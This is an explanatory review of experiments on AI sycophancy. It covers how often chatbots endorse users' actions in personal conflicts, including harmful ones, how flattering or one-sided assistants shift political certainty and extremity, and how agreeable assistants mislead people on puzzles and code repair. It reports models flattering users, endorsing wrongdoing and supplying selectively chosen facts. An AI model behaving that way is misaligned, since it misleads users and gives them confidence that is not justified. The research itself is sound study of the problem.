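Users also have to learn how much to discount the assistant's agreement. If they check surprising answers and accept agreeable ones, they will seldom catch the assistant agreeing with a mistake. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that this way of checking can make sycophancy the best policy for a company that wants its model to seem reliable, because agreeable answers are checked less often.

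### Telling the models apart

The models differ mainly in what they assume users know. Researchers could measure this by asking people how often an assistant would agree with them if they were wrong, then comparing the answers with the assistant's actual behaviour. Making an assistant suddenly more flattering would not distinguish between the models, because they all predict that unexpected flattery will push users towards their own leanings.

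Another test compares how people react to agreement and disagreement from the same assistant. With the half-automatic adviser, an aware tenant's confidence should rise by 9 percentage points after a yes and fall by 33 after a no. An unaware tenant's confidence should rise by 26 points after a yes and also fall by 33 after a no. People who discount flattery should therefore respond much more strongly to a no than to a yes.

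If people learn to discount an assistant's agreement, a given level of sycophancy should affect regular users less than newcomers, and the effect of an update that makes the assistant more flattering should fade as users get used to it. If they do not learn, their certainty should keep growing with each conversation. Researchers can also test whether this certainty is justified by checking whether people who say they are 90% sure after talking to an assistant are right 90% of the time. On Batista and Griffiths's account, certainty should rise while accuracy stays the same. If users can extract information from slanted advice, accuracy should rise as well.

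The feedback loop between user and chatbot needs to be tested separately. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking, and found that a model with influence in both directions fitted better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. The study did not control what the chatbot said, so some other cause could have driven both sides of the conversation. An experiment on a harmless topic could tailor an assistant's replies to one group of participants and show the same replies to a second group, regardless of what they wrote. If the loop matters, the first group should become more certain than the second.

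## Experiments on personal conflicts: feeling right and making amends

People who ask an assistant about a quarrel usually give only their own side. In the best-known study of the replies they get and how those replies affect them, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often models endorse users' actions. They then ran three preregistered experiments, with a total of 2,405 participants, on how endorsement changes people's view of a conflict and their willingness to make amends.

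### How often models side with the user

The team tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the figures describe models that are now more than a year old. The models answered three sets of messages:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum where strangers judge who was in the wrong. The team chose only posts whose authors the forum had blamed.
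- 6,560 single sentences from another Reddit forum, in which people mention doing or considering something potentially harmful, such as lying about having sent some documents or copying a former supervisor's signature onto their work.

For the forum posts, the models gave a one-word verdict. For the other two sets, GPT-4o sorted the replies into those that explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly rejected it, accepted it implicitly or took no position. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among all endorsements and rejections. Cheng and colleagues left out the other replies because people could not classify them reliably. Two annotators agreed 84% of the time when they only had to tell endorsement from rejection, but 49% when they used all four labels.

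| Messages | Models' average endorsement rate | Human endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Posts whose authors the forum had blamed | 51% | 0%, because of how the team chose them |
| Mentions of harmful actions | 47% | Not measured |

The headline result, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", is a difference in percentage points. An ordinary 49% increase would mean that models endorsed about 58% of actions where people endorsed 39%. In the *Science* paper's bar chart for the advice questions, Cheng and colleagues label each bar with its difference from the human rate of 39%, and the average difference is 48 points. The counts in their preprint confirm this, with individual models endorsing 77% to 94% of actions. Models therefore endorsed users' actions on these questions more than twice as often as people did. Stanford University's *AI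 overly affirms users asking for personal advice* applies the 49% to the advice questions and the forum posts together, where the gaps were 48 and 51 points respectively. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user, which greatly understates the gap.

The rates for advice also leave out most of the replies, because they took no explicit position. Such replies made up between 57% and 86% of answers, depending on the model, and 68% of human answers. Across all answers in the Cheng and colleagues preprint, the models endorsed the user's action in about 25% of cases and rejected it in about 3%, while people endorsed it in 12% and rejected it in 19%. Two of the smaller models, from Qwen and Mistral, endorsed users no more often than people did by this measure. Much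 of the difference therefore comes from how rarely the models told users they had done something wrong.

The result for the forum posts is harder to interpret. The models sided with 51% of the posters, but choosing verdicts at random would give a rate of about 50%. The result therefore shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not that they were biased towards the user. Showing bias would also require knowing how often they blamed people whom the forum had cleared. When the models could answer freely, the rate was slightly higher, at 56%.

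Some of the replies are too generous. One poster left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park after finding no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Another user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. According to Stanford University, the model replied that his actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

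Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that changing the pronouns or tone of a forum post can also flip a model's verdict. Calacci therefore considers the published rates "a bit of a floor", though rewording could presumably flip verdicts against the user as well.

Endorsement of the harmful actions ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. The sentences had no context, and a few were fairly innocent. One user wrote that they didn't have to do anything, so they wouldn't, and GPT-5 answered, "That's a powerful realization." Two research assistants checked a sample of the sentences. One judged that 85% mentioned actions that would be harmful to affirm, and the other put it at 97%.

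### Written dilemmas and real quarrels

The first two experiments used four dilemmas from the same forum. In each, its users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one, a man whose wife is six weeks pregnant shares the news with his parents and then his siblings during Christmas at his brother's house. His brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, hears the news from her husband and cries for the rest of the day.

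Participants imagined that they were the poster and read one reply. The sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's own answers, lightly edited. In the pregnancy dilemma, the sycophantic reply was that the man had handled things as cautiously as he could and should not feel guilty. For the challenging replies, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite its answers to follow the arguments of the forum's top comment. The rewritten reply to the pregnancy dilemma accused the man of a "lack of consideration". Participants then wrote a message to the other person, rated how right they had been, and rated how much they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings to measure repair intention.

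Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone in one of these experiments (2a), giving half of the participants a reply in the style of a close friend. In the other (2b), they told half of the participants that a person had written the reply. Neither change significantly affected how right participants felt or their intention to make amends, though participants rated the advice more highly when they thought it came from a person. The third experiment, the live-chat study of real conflicts, compared a sycophantic assistant with a challenging one.

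The table shows the estimated difference, in points on a scale from 1 to 7, between people who received sycophantic replies and people who received challenging ones, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Perceived rightness | Repair intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemmas, varying the tone (2a) | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Written dilemmas, varying the supposed author (2b) | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
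| Live chat about a real conflict (3) | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects in the live chats were much smaller than in the written dilemmas, but still clear. If the two groups were of equal size, Cohen's d was about 0.6 for perceived rightness and 0.26 for repair intention, so the assistant affected how right people felt more than their intention to repair the conflict.

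Cheng and colleagues also report the differences as percentages of the challenged group's average, so each group's average can be estimated. After sycophantic replies, average perceived rightness was between 5.1 and 5.3 in all three experiments. After challenging replies, it was about 3.3 and 3.6 in the two experiments with written dilemmas, but 4.2 in the live chats. Challenging replies may have had less effect in the live chats because people resist criticism of their own conduct, or because their own conflicts were less clear-cut than those the forum had judged.

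About 75% of people who received a challenging reply apologised or admitted fault in their message to the other person, compared with 50% of those who received a sycophantic reply. But that person was fictional, and the instructions asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong", which may have encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

Whether fewer apologies are a bad result depends on who was at fault. In the written dilemmas, the forum's verdict provides a standard, and the sycophantic replies moved people away from it. The live chats have no such standard, because the team deliberately asked for minor conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. The sycophantic assistant may have talked some people out of apologies they owed, but the challenging assistant, which condemned whatever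 the user had done, may also have made some people feel needlessly guilty.

Cheng and colleagues told both assistants to stay polite and empathetic, and not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. The difference in users' intention to make amends therefore does not simply reflect unprompted advice to apologise.

### Losing sight of the other person

Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophantic replies make people less willing to make amends by keeping their attention on themselves. For example, if a woman has left her brother out of a party and the assistant talks only about her wish for a quiet evening, she has little reason to think about how he felt. Earlier research found that people who focus on themselves are less inclined to repair a relationship.

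To look for this pattern, the team had GPT-4o label the assistants' replies in the live chats. The sycophantic assistant discussed the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the challenging assistant. The sycophantic assistant was also less likely to mention other people at all.

This was an exploratory analysis of the replies, so it does not show what participants were thinking. An assistant that has to argue that the user was wrong will naturally mention the person who got hurt. The replies therefore differed in both their verdict and their attention to the other person's perspective, and either difference could have affected the user. The sycophantic replies did not always ignore the other person. In the pregnancy dilemma, GPT-4o acknowledged the sister-in-law's loss and called her distress normal, but still said the poster was not in the wrong.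 To separate the two explanations, researchers would need one assistant that sides with users while explaining the other person's view, and another that tells users they were wrong without explaining that view.

### Which people to compare models with

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University commented on the study in a letter, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, which *Science* published in July 2026. Meng accepts that the experiments establish cause and effect, but questions the human baseline. The human answers came from columnists and from Reddit users whose comments other readers had rated highly, and they may be franker than the friends and relatives most people would ask. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," Meng writes, in a passage quoted in Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

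Cheng and colleagues replied under the same title, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. They argue that any single baseline is imperfect because the right one depends on the role people expect an assistant to play, and users often expect the same assistant to be an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. As a baseline, they chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as objective, and they found similar results with the judgements of paid online workers. They leave open whether friends would side with users more or less than strangers do.

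The disagreement is partly about what assistants are for. If users want an impartial opinion, strangers are a suitable comparison and the 48-point gap is a serious fault. If they want the kind of support a friend gives, some of the gap may be appropriate. Either way, Meng's objection applies only to the measurements of how often models endorse users, not to the results of the experiments, which compared people who received different replies.

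Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic, and that fewer people might use it. Simanaitis quotes the team's response that a warm style did not account for the effects in their experiment on tone. That experiment shows that a friendly assistant can deliver criticism without losing its influence. But all of the assistant's replies, warm or cold, judged the user to be right or wrong, so the experiment did not test an assistant that acknowledges people's feelings without saying whether they were right.

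The social psychologist Anat Perry, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), the commentary that accompanied the study. Perry told Scientific American that advice from real people can cause friction, which is unpleasant, "but we learn from it", and that people who receive distorted feedback instead gradually become worse at dealing with others. Myra Cheng has a similar worry and told Stanford University that people may "lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations".

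These predictions are about long-term use, but the experiments measured people only once, after a single reply or conversation. The argument also depends on the friction being informative. A friend who saw the quarrel can tell you something about your behaviour, but you learn no more from an assistant that always condemns what you did than from one that always approves.

### A test with a neutral assistant

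A more serious problem is that the experiments had no neutral group, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues also did not ask people before the live chats how right they felt, which would have helped. When they write that sycophancy increased people's conviction that they were right, they mean compared with criticism.

The comparison is still of some practical use because the sycophantic assistant resembled ordinary products. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 write the next reply at each turn of the experiment's conversations, both endorsed users' actions at rates much closer to the sycophantic assistant's than to the challenging one's. The experiment therefore roughly estimates the effect of switching people from the commercial models of 2025 to an assistant that always found fault with them. Few developers would want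 to build such an assistant, and switching to a balanced one might have a much smaller effect.

Later work suggests that researchers can keep people from taking neutral replies as approval. Yu and Rau asked about 1,000 people to rate replies to descriptions of conflicts, and found that replies seemed more sycophantic at each step of their five-level scale, as intended. Readers could tell a neutral reply from an affirming one, at least when comparing written examples. Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral assistant for live conversations. A model with no instructions about which side to take drafted each reply, and a second pass removed any remaining validation.

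In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, who include Cheng and Cinoo Lee, both authors of the *Science* study, users of a sycophantic assistant became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people. One possible reason was that the assistant had turned them against the people they discussed. The researchers tested this in a separate preregistered study of 1,099 people, using conflict scenarios. After a single conversation, those who had used the sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

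If Ibrahim and colleagues divided their participants equally between two groups, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17. It could have missed a smaller effect, but would probably have detected one as large as the effect on perceived rightness in the live chats.

This result is compatible with the earlier experiments because it concerns different outcomes. A person can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, for example by deciding that the quarrel was a misunderstanding. But the result weakens the explanation that sycophantic AI discourages apologies by making people forget the other side. Ibrahim and colleagues found in their three-week trial that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the neutral assistant's. Yet in the separate study, a conversation with a sycophantic assistant did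 not make people measurably worse at taking the other person's perspective, perhaps because they can consider that perspective even when the assistant leaves it out.

There is still strong evidence that an assistant's verdict influences people. People told they were right felt considerably more in the right than people told they were wrong. This was true in three experiments, with warm and cold replies, and whether or not people thought a machine had written them. It is still uncertain how much of the difference comes from flattery. To find out, researchers would need to measure how right people feel, and how strongly they intend to make amends, before and after they discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant. They would also need to ask participants some weeks later whether they had apologised.

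## Experiments on political opinions: extremity, certainty and self-image

Researchers can measure a political opinion on the same scale before and after a conversation, which makes it easier to separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. Political use of chatbots is also fairly common. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election and found that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote.

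### Agreement, disagreement and a chat about pets

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint that Rathje and colleagues posted in September 2025, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a sycophantic assistant told to validate their perspective, another with a challenging assistant that questioned their beliefs and offered alternatives, and a third with the default model. A control group talked to the AI about owning dogs and cats, so they used an AI but read no arguments about guns. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

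*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the sycophantic assistant raised attitude extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging assistant lowered extremity by 2.28 points. The two assistants therefore left people about five points apart in extremity, and flattery accounted for slightly more than half of that gap.

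Suppose two people rate their support for gun control at 80 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. A sycophantic assistant with the average effect would move them to about 83 and 17, widening the gap between them from 60 points to 65. A challenging assistant would narrow it to 55. These shifts are small. If people's distances from the midpoint were spread evenly between 0 and 50, the standard deviation would be about 14 points, and the sycophantic assistant's average effect of 2.68 points would be a Cohen's d of about 0.19. The shifts could still matter if they added up over several conversations, but an experiment with one conversation cannot test that.

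The increase in certainty was larger. The paper's title mentions overconfidence, but questions about gun control have no agreed correct answers, so it is hard to say whether people became more certain than they should have been.

The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Rathje and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that sycophantic assistants made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that challenging ones did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same results more cautiously, writing that such assistants "sometimes" shifted the attitudes people reported.

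### What the default model did

Rathje and colleagues expected the default GPT-4o to make opinions more extreme as well, but Iyer reports that it did not do so significantly. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore cite the study as finding "no effect of standard models". This is a reasonable reading of the extremity result, though the effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect. The third experiment did not include a default model, so it adds no evidence on this question.

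Iyer infers that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this setting. It may have had an agreeable tone but presented arguments from both sides. According to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026), the data editor of the *Financial Times* has argued that AI models tend to push users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. If so, a default assistant could be polite about a user's opinion and still moderate it.

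People who use an assistant every day may get less balanced answers than participants who talk to it once. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, used artificial users with different political views and found that the assistant adopted the user's framing. The audit did not measure how these answers affect people, but it suggests that a default model's effect could depend on how much information it has about the user's politics.

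### One-sided facts and validation

A sycophantic assistant usually validates the user's view and supplies facts that support it. It might tell someone who favours stricter gun laws that their concern for safety is admirable, and also list statistics that support such laws. The third experiment separated these behaviours. Some sycophantic assistants supplied supporting facts, while others validated the user's view without giving any. The challenging assistants also came in two versions, one that supplied facts and one that disagreed without them.

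When the assistants supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to the challenging one. Iyer reports no difference in extremity between the two groups when the assistants gave no facts. Enjoyment depended mainly on whether the assistant validated the user. Rathje and colleagues conclude that selected facts change opinions and that validation makes the conversation pleasant.

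This supports the account of Batista and Griffiths, in which people become more certain because they treat evidence chosen to suit them as a fair sample. It also fits the prediction from older psychology that an assistant could have this effect without complimenting the user.

In the versions with facts, the sycophantic assistant gave people reasons to hold their view more strongly, and the challenging assistant gave them reasons to doubt it. Either could have produced the difference between the groups, so the comparison does not show how much the agreeable facts contributed. Finding a significant gap between the two assistants with facts, but not without them, is also not enough to establish that facts matter more than validation. Researchers need to test whether the gap was significantly larger with facts than without them.

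If the conclusion is right, developers who remove only the compliments will make an assistant less enjoyable without much changing its effect on opinions. An assistant that is kind to users but gives them facts from both sides should remain mostly as enjoyable and have less effect on how extreme their opinions are.

### Self-image and perceived bias

Rathje and colleagues also asked participants to compare themselves with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Sycophantic assistants raised these ratings, which is a little surprising because the conversations were about political issues, not the participants' abilities. Perhaps people who hear that their opinion on immigration is thoughtful take it as evidence that they are thoughtful people, or perhaps the conversation puts them in a good mood that affects their other answers. A later three-week trial found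 no effect on self-image, so the change may be brief.

Participants regarded the sycophantic assistants as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side and differed only in whose side they took. Naive realism, people's conviction that they see things as they are, would produce this pattern.

People became less extreme and less certain after talking to the challenging assistants, even though they thought these assistants were biased. But they enjoyed these conversations less and, when they had a choice, preferred the sycophantic assistants. Outside an experiment, few people may therefore have conversations that would moderate their views.

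### Experiments that found no change in opinion

Other researchers have found that agreeable chatbots have no more effect on opinions than ordinary or disagreeing ones. Luettgau and colleagues asked British participants to research two of four issues: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. In one trial of 1,711 people, some used default GPT-4o and others used a version instructed either to support their existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements from 1 to 7 before and after their research.

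Researching a topic made people better at telling true statements from false ones, and the special instructions did not change this improvement (estimated effect 0.03, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.12). For comparison, researching a topic with either an AI or a search engine had an effect of 0.26 in the main trial. Luettgau and colleagues also found no differences in trust or political beliefs.

This is reassuring about how well informed people are, but it is a weak test of whether sycophancy polarises them. Suppose half the participants believe a false claim about immigration and half reject it. If an assistant moved everyone one point further towards their own side, the average would not change. Luettgau and colleagues did measure what they called extremism, but they counted people who crossed from one side of an issue to the other. Their measure would have missed someone who went from 5 to 7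 on the scale, which is the kind of change that Rathje and colleagues found.

A stronger challenge comes from *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), which did measure distance from the midpoint. In the experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and described their position on it. GPT-4.1 summarised the position, and participants checked the summary and rated how much they agreed with it. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Afterwards they rated the summary again.

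Neither agreement nor disagreement changed how extreme participants' positions were. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues had them rate a summary of their own view, so they probably started near the top of the scale and had little room to become more extreme. But they had plenty of room to become more moderate, and the disagreeing chatbots did not make them more moderate either. Participants had also chosen issues that mattered to them, so their opinions may have been unusually firm. Since the chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican, they may also have treated its agreement as one partisan's opinion, whereas an ordinary assistant can seem impartial.

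The conversations did change how people felt about the parties. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100, and subtracted the rating for the other party from the rating for the participant's own. The gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversation. The table compares each chatbot with one from the participant's own party that agreed with them. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

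| Chatbot | Gap in warmth between the parties | Satisfaction with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 |

Agreement from a chatbot that claimed to support the opposing party reduced hostility more than disagreement from any chatbot. Kim and colleagues attribute this to surprise, because people expect their own side to agree with them and learn something about the other side when it agrees. Agreement therefore does not always deepen political divisions. The satisfaction ratings suggest that people cared more about whether the chatbot agreed with them than about which party it claimed to support.

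Sun and Wang (2026) studied attitudes to self-driving cars, a less partisan subject. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the study found that agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI but left their attitudes largely unchanged.

### Chatbots that argue back

Before researchers tested whether sycophantic assistants entrench opinions, they found that assistants can change opinions by disagreeing with users. In an experiment published in 2024 by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with specific counterevidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

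Later experiments extended this to ordinary political debate. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that Schoenegger et al. (2026) found chatbots were often better at changing opinions than professional human debaters who had a financial incentive to persuade. It also describes research from 2025 which found that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they regard chatbots as more informative and less biased than human sources. This is compatible with the finding that people consider challenging assistants highly biased, since a chatbot that disagrees could seem more biased than one that agrees but still less biased than a human opponent.

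Chatbots that argue back may not persuade everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that tried to persuade them by appealing to political values. The chatbots shifted attitudes overall. Moderate participants who were open to other people's arguments seemed easiest to persuade, while some people with extreme views appeared to hold them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. This last pattern comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations, so it is a hypothesis to test in further experiments.

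These results are easier to reconcile with the work on sycophancy if the information in a conversation matters more than the assistant's attitude to the user. An assistant that counters a conspiracy theory with evidence and one that supports gun control with selected statistics both change opinions by giving people facts they did not have. The sycophantic one would then have less effect on well-known controversies, where people have already heard most of the arguments for their own side. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment on AI summaries of history in which the researchers similarly chose obscure events because they expected that familiar ones, such as the September 11 attacks, would not produce the same shifts. Gun control and abortion are among the most familiar political issues, so the shifts that Rathje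 and colleagues measured may understate how much a sycophantic assistant can change opinions on less familiar ones, such as a local planning dispute.

### How long the effects last

Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes immediately before and after a conversation, so their results do not show whether people were still more extreme the next day. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who invited participants to a second survey at least four weeks later, presented as an unrelated study; 1,627 of them took part. The differences in how people felt about the parties had disappeared, but one effect remained. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party's members as further from their own position than did people whose chatbot had agreed.

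Kim and colleagues treat their immediate results as upper limits on lasting change, because some participants may only have been responding to a conversation they had just had. The same caution applies to the 2.68-point rise in extremity. The conspiracy experiment shows that one conversation can have a lasting effect, but that conversation gave people detailed evidence against a belief, whereas a sycophantic assistant gives them more reasons for an opinion they already hold. They may forget those reasons within days, or keep returning to the assistant for new ones.

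## Experiments on problems with a right answer

Someone who becomes surer of an opinion on gun control may or may not be making a mistake. With a puzzle or a faulty computer program, researchers know the answer and can check whether the extra confidence is justified. They can also compare people who start with the right answer with people who start with a wrong one and need correcting.

### What average accuracy hides

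Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question. Sixty of them are right, and everyone is 70% sure. They then consult an assistant that agrees with whatever they said, and their confidence rises to 85%. The table also shows what would happen if they instead consulted an assistant that never flatters and is correct 80% of the time, assuming they accept whatever answer they get.

| | 60 who began right | 40 who began wrong | All 100 |
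|---|---|---|---|
| Right before any advice | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Right after the agreeing assistant | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Right after the franker assistant | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Confidence before any advice | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Confidence after the agreeing assistant | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The agreeing assistant leaves accuracy at 60%, but 40 people are now 85% sure of a wrong answer and have less reason to check it. A study that measured only accuracy would miss this harm.

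The franker assistant corrects 32 people and misleads 12 who were right. The harm from sycophancy therefore depends on how many people start out wrong. If 90 of the 100 had started out right, 90 would have ended up right with the agreeing assistant and only 80 with the franker one. Experiments on problems that most people initially get wrong will tend to make sycophancy look more harmful than experiments on easier problems.

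### A number puzzle with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people through Prolific for a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task, a puzzle that most people get wrong. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the hidden rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. A chatbot, GPT-5.1, then supplied a second sequence and later a third, and participants guessed and rated again each time. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, so a guess with any extra condition, such as "increasing even numbers", counted as wrong.

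Suppose a participant guesses "numbers that go up by 2" and rates it 70. A chatbot that picks sequences to fit her guess might show her 8, 10, 12, which would make her surer even though it fits her rule and the true one equally well. A chatbot that picks sequences to contradict her guess might show her 2, 8, 14, and she would have to think again. A random set of even numbers, such as 14, 6, 40, would show her that the numbers need not go up.

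Batista and Griffiths assigned participants at random to five versions of the chatbot. Four of them differed in how they chose the sequences:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
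| With no special instructions (default model) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13.2 to 34.0).

Contradictory sequences helped less. Of the participants who saw them, 14.1% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those who saw agreeable ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that a contradiction rules out only the current guess. After seeing 2, 8, 14, our participant might switch to "even numbers that go up in equal steps", which is still too narrow, and she will see only one more sequence.

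The effect on confidence was much clearer. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guesses, even though those guesses were wrong, and fell by 15.8 points when the sequences contradicted them (d = 1.02).

Most people who saw random sequences also failed, but they seem to have realised it. Their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points on a 100-point scale, so the average ended no higher than about 43. Among the people who used the default model, 94% were wrong, but their average confidence rose slightly.

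The fifth version praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. In this group, 11.8% found the rule. With about 100 people in each group, chance could easily explain the difference from the default model, so praise did not make the puzzle measurably harder. As in the political experiments, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the praise.

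Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default model had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses, but their statistical test was lenient. Two groups' discovery rates counted as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 points, twice the default model's entire rate. Their changes in confidence counted as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.3 points, more than confidence rose in either group. The results are consistent with similar effects but do not rule out sizeable differences.

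The random-sequence group had the most dropouts, and 16.1% of the group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw agreeable sequences. The people who left may have been the most confused. But even if 16% of the group had left without a final guess, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

A bigger limitation is that nobody did the puzzle alone. In Wason's original version, people choose their own test sequences and usually pick ones that fit their guess, so they might do as badly without a chatbot as with the default model. The experiment shows that the default model helped people much less than random examples would have, but not that it made them worse at the puzzle.

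### Novices fixing faulty programs

The number puzzle is abstract and took most people about five minutes. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to real work. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, one that predicted whether people had high incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each.

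Each student repaired one program with a sycophantic assistant and the other with a corrective one, in varying order, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both assistants used GPT-4.1 and were meant to differ only when a student held a mistaken belief. For example, the income program was overfitting, meaning it had learned its examples too closely to do well on new ones. If a student asked how to fix underfitting, the opposite problem, the sycophantic assistant was meant to go along with the mistake and the corrective one to point it out.

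Bo and colleagues tested the assistants beforehand on 80 questions that contained misconceptions and 80 that did not. On the questions with misconceptions, an AI judge rated the corrective assistant's answer more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic assistant's 23% of the time. On the others, the two did about equally well.

The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, using a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the faulty program, and 100% meant that it matched a version with all four mistakes fixed. Students averaged 49% with the corrective assistant and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% average was not significantly above 0%, and the results varied so widely that some students must have made their programs worse. With only 24 participants, the 95% interval for the gap between the two assistants is wide,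 from roughly 17 to 72 percentage points.

Bo and colleagues also recorded how the students used the assistants. The students asked both assistants questions based on misconceptions at similar rates, and relied on both to a similar extent. But they spent about 47% of their working time acting on unhelpful advice from the sycophantic assistant, compared with 3% for the corrective one. One student got code for a problem the program did not have, then spent several messages trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot." The researcher who designed the experiment led the classification of these episodes, so the classification was more open to influence from the researcher's expectations than the program scores were.

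Most students did not notice the difference in agreeableness. When interviewers asked them to compare the two assistants, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference, and another five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Only seven described anything like sycophancy. On average, the students rated the two assistants as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. But they rated the corrective assistant higher for suggesting alternative ideas and felt they had improved the program more with it, so they were partly aware of the difference. Some blamed their own questions for the sycophantic assistant's poor advice.

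The experiment's design probably made the gap larger than it would be in everyday use. A separate model, which had the list of planted mistakes, checked each message and passed the student's errors to both assistants. The corrective assistant therefore had help identifying errors, many of which an ordinary chatbot might miss.

The researchers also had students write down their theories about the faults and encouraged them to start from these. In pilot tests, people who simply asked what was wrong with the code got similar answers from both assistants, because they had not stated a belief for the sycophantic one to endorse. This suggests that asking an open question before mentioning a theory is an easy precaution for users.

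### Starting right and starting wrong

Bo and colleagues measured beliefs as well as performance. Before and after using each assistant, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers then reversed the ratings of the false statements, so that a positive score always meant a correct belief. The two kinds of starting belief gave different results:

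| Belief before using the assistant | After the sycophantic assistant | After the corrective assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wrong | No significant change | Significant move towards the truth |

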